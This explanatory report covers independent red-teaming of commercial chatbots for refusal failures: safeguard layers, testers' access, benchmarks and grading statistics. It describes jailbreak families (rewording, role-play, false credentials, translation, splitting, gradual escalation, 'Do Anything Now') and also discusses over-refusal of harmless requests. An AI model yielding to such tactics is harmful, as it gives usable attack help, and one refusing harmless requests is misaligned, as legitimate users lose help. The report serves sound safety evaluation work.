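# Independent red-teaming of commercial chatbots for refusal failures

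## Refusals, refusal failures and the people who test for them

Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok refuse some requests. Their developers train them to withhold help with violence, weapons and serious crime, and add safeguards around the model in case the training fails. In independent red-teaming, third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer, test these protections by acting as a hostile or harmful user would and recording the chatbot's responses. The term "red-teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team imitates an adversary's attack to find weak points, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a primer from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

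Most people learn of this work through headlines. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that the guardrails on all four of those chatbots had failed to stop federal investigators. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covered a test of ten chatbots by CNN and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). A reader cannot tell from either headline what the testers counted as help or which version of each product they used. The test behind Dille's story, which GAO describes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took place in spring 2026, and GAO released the results in November. These dates matter because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in between.

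### What counts as a failure

A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines a request for harmful help. A refusal failure is a reply, or a whole conversation, that gives harmful help the developer's own policy forbids. Some replies open with a warning or an apology and then give the help anyway. This is hedged compliance, and it counts as a failure no matter how strongly the opening is worded.

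The developer's policy is the natural standard for judging replies, since it is what the company has promised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, uses as its main measure the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow. Outsiders often write their own rubric, a set of scoring instructions, because a public usage policy is too general to settle every reply. The same reply can therefore pass under one standard and fail under the other. If a user has talked of attacking someone at a public building, a campaign group may count giving the building's address as help, while the developer may regard it as information on any map.

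People disagree about whether public information can count as harmful help, and developers' other documents mostly suggest that it can't. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compares companies' policies for handling severe risks. It reports that Microsoft assigns a model to its lowest risk class for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the model does not respond or responds with information that is already public. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. By these standards, a reply can breach a usage policy but add little to the danger. The counterargument is that gathering and ordering scattered facts is a large part of planning, and GAO's investigators found that the chatbots did this in hours rather than weeks or months.

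The law provides a third standard, but one that can rarely be used to judge a single reply. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, but it does not list the requests a chatbot must decline.

### One request, several layers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a plan to attack a crowded building. The message may first go through an input filter, usually a smaller model that scores text for prohibited subjects and can block the message before the chatbot answers. The filter is best at catching blunt requests like this one, and will probably let through a message that looks innocent on its own.

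The request then goes to the chatbot's model, which is trained to decline requests of this kind. The model can use the earlier conversation as context, so it may detect a purpose that a single message doesn't reveal. But training doesn't guarantee a refusal, and the model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. If the model answers, an output filter may check the reply and cut it off or remove it. This filter helps when the user has disguised the request, because a harmful reply is often easier to recognise than the request that produced it.

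Account enforcement works more slowly. Automated systems or staff review conversations for signs of abuse, and the company can suspend the user. A suspension can prevent further replies, but it comes too late for those the user has already read. OpenAI similarly describes its protection against cyber misuse as refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption". GAO's investigators obtained their plans despite denials, removed information and suspended accounts.

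A test's result therefore depends on which layers the test includes. The app includes every layer, along with the developer's standing instructions to the model. The programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own software, may include the developer's filters but leaves most of the instructions to the customer. The bare model has only its training. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or staging a request to get it past a safeguard that would normally stop it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the bare model, and it cautions that they measure "one layer" of its safeguards. A filter may therefore catch a failure seen in those tests before it reaches a ChatGPT user. The app can also fail where the bare model refuses, for instance if a search tool brings in material that the model then summarises.

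### Why developers do not simply refuse more

A developer could quickly reduce refusal failures by making the chatbot decline more often, but this would also increase false refusals, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it may refuse a toxicology student's question because a poisoner could ask it in the same words.

Because attackers are rare, a filter can block far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages on a dangerous-sounding subject, ten of them from people who mean harm, and its filter catches nine in ten harmful messages while wrongly blocking one in a hundred harmless ones. The filter stops nine messages from attackers and about ten thousand from everyone else. Tightening it to catch the tenth attacker would block even more harmless messages.

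A better model can handle harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessors in both respects and was also less likely to add judgmental caveats. However, OpenAI ran those evaluations without its system-level safeguards, so the results don't show how often a filter would have blocked harmless messages. Outside testers can also miss excessive refusals, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusal failures.

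Some harmful requests cannot be caught by a filter that looks only at the words. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop at which regulators, academics and trust-and-safety staff tried to provoke harmful replies from several language models. The models consistently refused overt requests for harmful material, such as detailed instructions for violence, but did much worse when the harm depended on the situation. One participant, playing a person with depression, asked a factual question about New York landmarks that was alarming in the circumstances, and the chatbot treated it as an ordinary tourist question. Participants also showed that a model that would refuse to explain bomb-making could still help a stalker by giving what appeared to be dating advice. No change to a list of banned subjects would have prevented these replies,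 but one workshop cannot establish how common they are, and the models tested are now old.

The alternative is to consider who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, including limits on dangerous activities and graphic violence. It also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a more conservative refusal boundary for users the company flags as potentially high risk. That boundary covers more "dual use" requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. These measures spare the toxicology student some false refusals if the predictions are right, but an attacker with a new account has no record to flag. They also complicate testing, because an evaluator who sends fifty hostile prompts from one account may trigger the flag early and spend the rest of the session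 measuring a boundary that a new user would never meet.

### Who does the testing, and who pays

GAO works for Congress and is publicly funded. AI institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are also government bodies, but much of their testing relies on developers' cooperation. Campaign groups like CCDH depend on donors, newsrooms pay for their own investigations, and academics mostly use research grants. Anyone in these groups can open a chatbot account without asking the developer.

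Specialist nonprofits and security firms often need the developer to give them access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security lab, both tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Concerns about funding are greatest when the developer pays. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work. Accenture is big enough not to depend on one client, but a small firm whose whole market is two or three developers would be in a weaker position to publish bad news.

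### What each level of access can reveal

An ordinary account shows testers the product as the public gets it. CCDH and CNN tested the default free versions, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). If a tester obtains help through such an account, other people plausibly could too, and the developer cannot dismiss the result as an artefact of a laboratory set-up. But the tester sees only the chatbot's reply. They cannot tell whether a filter or the model blocked a request, or whether a successful request led company staff to review the account later. Results from a free version also do not carry over to a paid one, which may run a different model.

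With paid access to the programming interface, a researcher can send thousands of prompts automatically and repeat each one many times under the same settings. This gives a far steadier estimate of how often the model fails. The estimate applies only to that interface, and the app may fail more or less often.

Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix failures before users encounter them, but time is usually short. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Some arrangements run longer. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings and repeated rounds of probing, strengthening and retesting, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and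 UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which relays OpenAI's account of the work.

UK AISI also received non-public testing resources and specially built configurations. With this kind of access, testers can check how much each safeguard contributes. If switching off one filter makes no difference to the results, that filter was probably adding little. UK AISI's access also led to the discovery of failures that would have been harder for outside attackers to reproduce. These failures are a valuable warning for developers, but a reader judging the risk from the public product can't assume that many real users could reach them.

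Some testers also use a "helpful-only" version, a model without its usual refusals, to learn what the safeguards block. SecureBio tested pre-release and helpful-only versions of Astra, plus two configurations with safeguards. Because refusals make knowledge harder to measure, SecureBio excluded refused questions from the accuracy it reported on its question-and-answer tests. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 50%. This correction works well only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, which may not be true for dangerous subjects. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it hardly ever refuses, but testing one doesn't show how often the public would get the same help.

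Since September 2026, some companies have begun to embed independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Much of this work concerns models that act against their developers' wishes rather than users who ask for harmful help, though Accenture's work at Anthropic includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards.

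Evaluators with deep access face limits on what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the pace of research rather than refusals, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that there were redactions. A journalist with a free account sees far less but can publish it without any company's permission.

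### From 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were posting jailbreaks online. One popular technique, "Do Anything Now", asked the model to play a character without safeguards and required no programming skill. Companies began to publish safety policies in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, all of which included safeguards on deployment. The safeguards remained fragile. That month, GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* cited researchers who said they had bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of misalignment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. By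 autumn outside testing had become routine, and it ranged from the work of assessors embedded at OpenAI, whom the company named on 16 November, to a covert test by GAO, which released its results on 18 November.

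## How rewording, role-play and long conversations change the answer

The leading chatbots refuse most blunt requests for harmful help. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six commercial models wrote refusals to between 70% and 96% of 97 plainly harmful prompts from a public test set. Claude Opus 5 was near the bottom of that range, but a filter blocked a further 18.6% of its prompts. Plain requests have become a poor way to tell good models apart, and OpenAI added harder prompts to its tests of GPT-5.6 for this reason. It built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

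### Comparing plain and altered requests

In the basic experiment, testers send a harmful request in plain words and then in an altered form, and attribute any difference in the failure rate to the alteration. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) ran a large version for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and reported it in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*. They sent 1,200 plain prompts to 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then applied every tactic in their collection to every prompt, and used the same grader to judge all the replies. Their main measure, the "resilience gap", is the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share for altered ones.

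The average share of safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07% when the requests were altered, and every model did worse. The share fell from 75% to 56% for violent crime, and from 80% to 56% for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

The average hides large differences between tactics. Two had a large effect and one had almost none. All but one made at least one model safer, because the model either detected the tactic or misinterpreted the altered request. An attacker would keep only the tactics that work, so an average over all of them understates what a persistent user could get. A tester can also make every model look better by adding weak tactics. MLCommons (2026) has since proposed classifying tactics before testing them, because improvised collections make results hard to reproduce or defend.

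The same grader scored plain and altered requests, but it was probably more accurate on the plain ones, so part of the 20-point gap may be grader error. When Goel and colleagues checked the grader on 921 labelled items altered with the same tactics, it wrongly failed 29.7% of harmless replies and wrongly passed 17.1% of harmful ones. At those error rates, a model that never gave harmful help would score only about 70% on altered requests. The average score on plain requests was well above 70%, which suggests the grader made fewer errors there.

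The model's version and settings must also stay the same. Newer versions are not always safer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai improved the results, so a tester who sent plain requests through the app and altered ones through the programming interface could not separate the effect of the alterations from that of the instructions. Filters cause a similar problem, because an alteration that gets past a filter raises the failure rate even if the model itself behaves as before. In one test of false refusals, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* attributes 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals to a filter and the rest to the model.

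The number of tries is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. If a plain request succeeds on 5% of tries, ten rewordings that make no difference would still succeed at least once about 40% of the time, assuming the tries are independent. A fair test therefore gives the plain request ten tries as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead accounts for persistence by ranking four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

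### The main families of tactics

Rewording replaces the terms that mark a request as dangerous with milder or less direct ones. Filters and models are trained on examples of harmful requests and may not match the new wording to them. Attackers can automate the rewording. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on malicious use describes systems in which AI models rewrite a request and judge each version until one succeeds, so a safeguard that stops nearly every version can still fail.

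Fiction and role-play put the request inside a story or ask the chatbot to answer as a character. Developers want their chatbots to help with crime novels, so they can't block all violent fiction. The model may also treat real instructions as part of the story. According to GAO, developers have programmed their systems to stop the best-known attack of this kind, but role-play can still work, particularly when combined with other techniques.

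Some users claim a profession or purpose that would make the request legitimate. The chatbot usually can't check the claim, and refusing everyone who makes one would turn away legitimate users. Sometimes users don't need to make a claim. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits without any stated malicious purpose. Defenders also develop exploits, so these ten results are not clear refusal failures, but the model seems to have responded more to the stated intent than to the work itself.

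Testers can put the same request in another language, in code or in some other encoding. Developers design most safety training and filters for ordinary English, but the model can read a much wider range of text.

A user can also split a request into parts that look harmless on their own and combine the answers afterwards. A safeguard that scores one message at a time has nothing to block. If the parts are spread over several conversations, only monitoring the whole account can connect them.

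Gradual escalation starts with a harmless subject and moves towards the harmful one in small steps. Each message asks for only a little more than the chatbot has already given, and no message has to resemble the direct request that the safeguard would catch.

### How much role-play and public jailbreaks change the result

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared plain requests with the same requests inside four role-play framings, each of which supplied a professional or scholarly purpose. The study used 920 harmful requests and four open-weight models. Refusal rates on the plain requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and the test set. The rates averaged over the four framings ranged from 0% to 10.4%.

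The comparison was flawed, as the paper acknowledges, because for three of the four models the plain requests came with a short standing instruction and the role-play requests did not. The effects were still large in a second experiment that kept the instruction constant. Adding a single part of the framing raised the rate of harmful compliance by as much as 53.7 percentage points on average, and some parts that had little effect alone had a much larger effect in combination. The models are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots and had no filters, so commercial products may fail less often.

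Newer models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. CAISI tested each model with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. This favours the attacker, yet GLM-5.2 still complied fully with only a small share of the malicious cyber requests. It was weaker on sensitive biology questions, where it complied more often than the American models both with and without a jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, blocked every direct request but failed on 98% to 100% of altered ones, with almost no loss in the quality of its answers. The two tests used different prompts and attacks, so their results can't be used to rank the models. Developers can also train against public jailbreaks, so a good score against them is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks a skilled tester chooses for a particular test.

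### Why safety training fails on altered requests

In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for these failures. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates them as competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Under the first, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a well-staged request makes these aims conflict. This fits role-play, where refusing would mean breaking off a task the model has learned to perform. Under the second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. For example, a model may have learned a language from millions of pages but seen hardly any refusals in it.

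Work since 2025 suggests that the model often notices the harm, though the second explanation might seem to imply otherwise. Chowdhury and colleagues matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, then measured how differently the model processed the two. While the model was reading a role-played request that it went on to answer, the difference kept 75% to 80% of the strength it had for plain requests, measured in the later layers of three models. At the point where the reply begins, only 9% to 14% remained, compared with 26% to 30% when the model refused despite the role-play.

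The model therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction had much less influence on the start of the answer. When the researchers edited the model's internal state at that point, they could restore refusals without changing the prompt, in some settings for every request they tried. This is causal evidence, although they tested the edits on the same requests they had used to design them. A developer who applied such a fix directly would also get more false refusals, because similar edits increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

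Research on African languages supports the same conclusion. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal that English prompts did, for most combinations of language and model. The paper attributes this to models representing the harmful concept without connecting it to refusal. If that is right, developers would have to strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing, as well as teaching models to recognise more kinds of harm. However, a weak internal signal does not show how often a model's replies will actually give harmful help.

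### Requests in other languages

The best-known result on language, also the most dated, comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach. In 2023 they translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, which raised the rate at which the prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

Recent studies have found much smaller gaps between English and other languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone now rarely produces harmful replies, though every model still did best in English. The choice of language affected how often replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, but had no statistically significant effect on harmful replies for any single model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and found no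 unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. Software did both the translation and the grading, and the highest rate, 24% on one set of Yoruba prompts, rests on six replies that no Yoruba speaker had checked. The fall from 79% to 9% is not a controlled comparison because the two studies used different models.

State AI institutes and government offices from several countries ran a more careful test, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated more than 6,000 prompts, tested two open-weight models in ten languages and had people review the replies. Results in other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of those in English. Protection was weakest when the prompts also contained a jailbreak, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about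 half of these. In some languages, including Cantonese and Malay, the models gave warnings and then partial harmful instructions (hedged compliance). On privacy, the best of the other languages scored higher than English, by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other. An acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the gap between languages may reflect poor fluency rather than harmful help.

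The size of the gap between the same two languages depends on the model. *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) tested five models in English and Portuguese, with a person labelling the replies. GPT-4o gave appropriate replies 88.55% of the time in English and 87.73% in Portuguese. Sugarloaf 4.0, a model built for translation work, fell from 90.30% in English to 79.39% in Portuguese.

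Switching language can also make a chatbot too cautious. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, found that safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Some models refused harmless prompts in less common scripts, while others let unsafe replies through. At the workshop run by Weedon and colleagues, models that had kept to appropriate limits in English offered unrequested advice on infidelity when replying in Spanish.

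Translation sometimes changes what a request asks for, although all these comparisons assume it doesn't. Reviewers in the joint exercise judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer asked for anything illegal. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists mixed-language prompts among the inputs on which safety training can be less effective. Some filters now cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that much of their training data is machine-translated English. These filters may recognise a translated English threat more reliably than one a native speaker would write.

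### Long conversations

Conversations are harder to compare with plain requests because each message may depend on the last reply. A tester can fix every message in advance, which makes the test repeatable but can leave the user responding to something the chatbot never said. A tester can also improvise, as GAO's investigators did, but then no two conversations are the same. A conversation of twenty messages also gives the chatbot twenty chances to fail, so a higher failure rate may come from the extra chances rather than the gradual build-up.

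A long conversation can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them. When Cisco (2026) moved from single messages to conversations, the change in failure rate ranged from a fall of 34.74 percentage points to a rise of 55.25, depending on the model. The extra context can help a model work out what the user wants, and developers have been training for this. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on severe cases in which the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Both findings come from the companies' own tests. The improvements address splitting and escalation, tactics that depend on a safeguard considering each message separately.

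### Whether altered requests get worse answers

A common objection to jailbreak tests is that a high failure rate overstates the harm, because a model that is also decoding a cipher or playing a part may give poor answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) provided broad evidence for this. Researchers can't easily check the accuracy of dangerous instructions, so the experiments used models trained to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where they could grade the answers. Attacks that got past the refusals often made the answers less accurate, a loss the paper calls the jailbreak tax.

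Jailbreaks now reduce the accuracy of the strongest models less than they once did. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when given the most time to reason. Opus 4.6 still did better on every set than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who can choose between models may therefore get better answers from a strong model that has been jailbroken than from a weaker one that hasn't.

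The objection is strongest for weaker models and for complicated encodings, which those models often fail to decode. Role-play and other attacks in ordinary language only slightly reduced the performance of every model above Haiku. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. The loss may be larger on long practical tasks. In a preliminary test where the model had to act over many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

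These figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do in practice. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which few real users would do. The questions were also multiple-choice, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing a complete and correct plan.

The objection was stronger for the free-form replies that CAISI measured. The most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies to malicious cyber requests, so some replies that no longer looked like refusals contained little useful information. However, CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, and a reply can contain the right keywords and still be wrong.

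## Fixed sets of prompts, and how replies are scored

Counting keywords, as CAISI did, is one of several ways to score a reply to a harmful request. The choice of method matters most in a benchmark, where testers write the prompts in advance, send the same ones to every model and score all the replies by the same rules. Because testers don't improvise, other people can repeat the test, and a difference between two models' scores is more likely to come from the models themselves.

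### How testers build and grade a set

Testers usually start from a list of harms and write one or more requests for each. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in the first run of its benchmark, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article by its executive director. Testers can aim for broad coverage or favour requests that have worked before. Cisco tried to balance the two when it tested 15 proprietary models in 2026. Requests that have worked before separate strong models from weak ones, but they also raise failure rates. Cisco warns readers not to treat its rates as estimates of how often such failures happen in real use.

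Running the set is mostly automatic. A program sends each prompt, usually through the programming interface, and stores the reply. A model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next, so sending each prompt many times shows how reliable its refusals are. On a fixed budget, however, repeating prompts means testing fewer of them, which narrows coverage.

Grading the replies is the hardest step. HarmBench, released in 2024, became a common reference point because it gave researchers a shared list of 510 harmful behaviours and a shared way to judge replies. It tested 33 models, using one message and one reply per test. A classifier, a model trained for the purpose, labelled each reply according to whether it carried out the behaviour.

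StrongREJECT, also from 2024, addressed a weakness in the graders of the time, many of which counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it was vague or useless. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for specificity and again for convincingness, converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the two. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets 0.5 and 0.75, for a score of 0.625. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, like a refusal. A convincing wrong answer can still score as high as a correct one, which matters most for weapons, where few graders have the knowledge to check.

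AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard and also tests single messages. MLCommons keeps part of the prompt set private and reports a grade instead of a raw failure rate. To earn the top grade, a model must break the rules in fewer than one reply in a thousand. The lower grades depend on how a model compares with a reference built from other models, so a "good" model does about as well as the reference. No model earned the top grade when MLCommons published its first results in December 2024. The threshold is so low that if the grader wrongly failed one acceptable reply in 500, even a model that never broke the rules would miss the top grade.

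More recent results from the same consortium are worse, though they cover only open-weight models. In the jailbreak test by Goel and colleagues, about one in five replies failed even when the prompt contained no jailbreak.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a refusal failure. In Cisco's single-turn test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 44 of 2,006 prompts, a rate of 2.19%.

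People can disagree about what counts as an attempt under this definition. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts five times each and gets 20 harmful replies. The failure rate per try is 4% (20 out of 500). The share of prompts that produced at least one harmful reply could be anywhere from 4%, if all 20 replies came from the same four prompts, to 20%, if each came from a different prompt. The per-try and per-prompt rates are both correct, but a headline that gives only one could mislead.

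The distinction matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, the chance that a hundred tries all fail is about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that refuses 99% of the time is therefore weak protection against someone who can ask a hundred times without losing their account.

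In practice, repeated tries at a prompt often aren't independent. One model might answer each harmful prompt on 1% of tries, while another might always answer one prompt in a hundred and never answer the rest. Both have an attack success rate of 1%, so a benchmark that sends each prompt once can't distinguish them. After a hundred tries at each prompt, the first model will have failed on about 63% of the prompts and the second on the same 1%. The formula gives the right answer only for the first model. The second would be easier to fix, since its developer could find the failing prompts and train on them.

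The refusal rate also depends on the mix of subjects. In Tech Against Terrorism's first test, models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms. At those rates, a set made up of three explosives prompts for every firearms prompt would give a refusal rate of about 68%, and the reverse proportions would give about 45%. Two benchmarks can therefore give different refusal rates for the same model without either being wrong, and rates broken down by subject are usually more useful than the total.

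Chance also adds uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n attempts, an approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,006 prompts per model, the largest margin in Cisco's single-turn results was 2.11 percentage points. With 90 prompts and a failure rate of one third, the margin is almost 10 points. Even a model that gave no harmful replies to 90 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

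### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss a harmful reply, which makes the model look safer than it is, or flag a harmless one, which makes it look less safe. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it does not flag. Testers estimate both by having people label a sample of replies and comparing those labels with the grader's.

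If both figures are known, a simple correction gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20% of replies as failures. The formula gives a corrected failure rate of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6%. At that rate, about 176 of 1,000 replies would be harmful, and the grader would flag about 159 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 41 of the 824 harmless replies, which brings the total to 200, or 20%.

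The correction is modest here, but it can be very large when failures are rare. With the same grader, an observed failure rate of 5% implies a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce that 5%. The leading models' single-turn rates are now in this range. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 2.19% could be entirely false alarms if the grader wrongly flagged just over 2% of harmless replies. Cisco's report treats the reliability of its grading as out of scope and cautions that its rates aren't an absolute measure of harm.

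Applying the correction with the error rates that Goel and colleagues published reduces the average failure rate for altered requests from 39.93% to about 19%. Those error rates don't fit the plain requests, where the grader probably did better. A correction is less accurate when the replies people labelled differ from the replies the grader scored, so testers should check the grader separately for each kind of prompt.

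### Why the rate needs false refusals beside it

A tester can pair harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subjects to find out whether a low attack success rate comes from good judgement or from refusing too much. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 prompts of each kind. The first gives harmful help 20 times and refuses 300 harmless requests. The second gives harmful help 40 times and refuses 30. The first looks twice as safe on attack success rate alone, but choosing the second would mean 270 fewer false refusals in exchange for 20 more harmful replies. That exchange would probably not be worthwhile for biological weapons but would be for questions about kitchen knives, so the better model depends on the subject even when both figures are known.

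Writing fair harmless prompts is difficult. If they are too obviously innocent, every model will answer them and the test won't distinguish between models. If they are too close to the harmful ones, people will disagree about which should get an answer. Tech Against Terrorism's first test illustrates the second problem. It presented the same requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. It counted detailed answers to the research version as failures, which makes sense because a terrorist can claim to be a researcher, but it gave models no credit for helping real researchers. Hadley reports no rate of false refusals, so it isn't clear whether the models that ranked safest were better at judging requests or just refused more.

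### Terrorism requests to 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism released its results on 1 July 2026 and called the benchmark the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reports that 57% of replies were full refusals and 15% were hedged compliance. It also reports that around a third of replies gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

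The categories behind the three figures can overlap, because refusal and hedged compliance describe the form of a reply, while usable help describes its value to an attacker. DW, the German broadcaster, put the share of usable replies at 32%. If no full refusal contained usable help, those replies came from the 43% that weren't full refusals, and about three in four of that group were usable. The other 11% of all replies would have engaged with the request but offered little beyond what a web search would. Even if every hedged reply was usable, at least 17% of all replies must have given usable help without opening with a refusal.

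This is an inference, because neither the press release nor Hadley's article explains how the shares fit together, but the results for stated purpose support it. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research. Suppose each version made up a third of the set. If "complied" meant anything short of a full refusal, the average would be 43%, and models would have complied with about 70% of requests that gave no purpose. It would be odd if giving no purpose worked so much better than claiming to do research. With an average of 32%, the rate for those requests would be only 37%, which falls between the other two.

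Hadley writes that the organisation graded nearly 2,500 replies in total, or about 90 per model. The press release could suggest a much larger test, because it describes almost 2,500 prompts, which would mean more than 67,000 replies if every model had received all of them. With three versions of each request, 90 replies cover only about 30 different requests per model, barely more than one for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. The overall averages are fairly reliable, but the margin of error for a single model is roughly 10 points, and probably more because the three versions of a request are so similar. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The order of those three may be due to chance, but the gap between them and the bottom of the ranking is more likely to be real.

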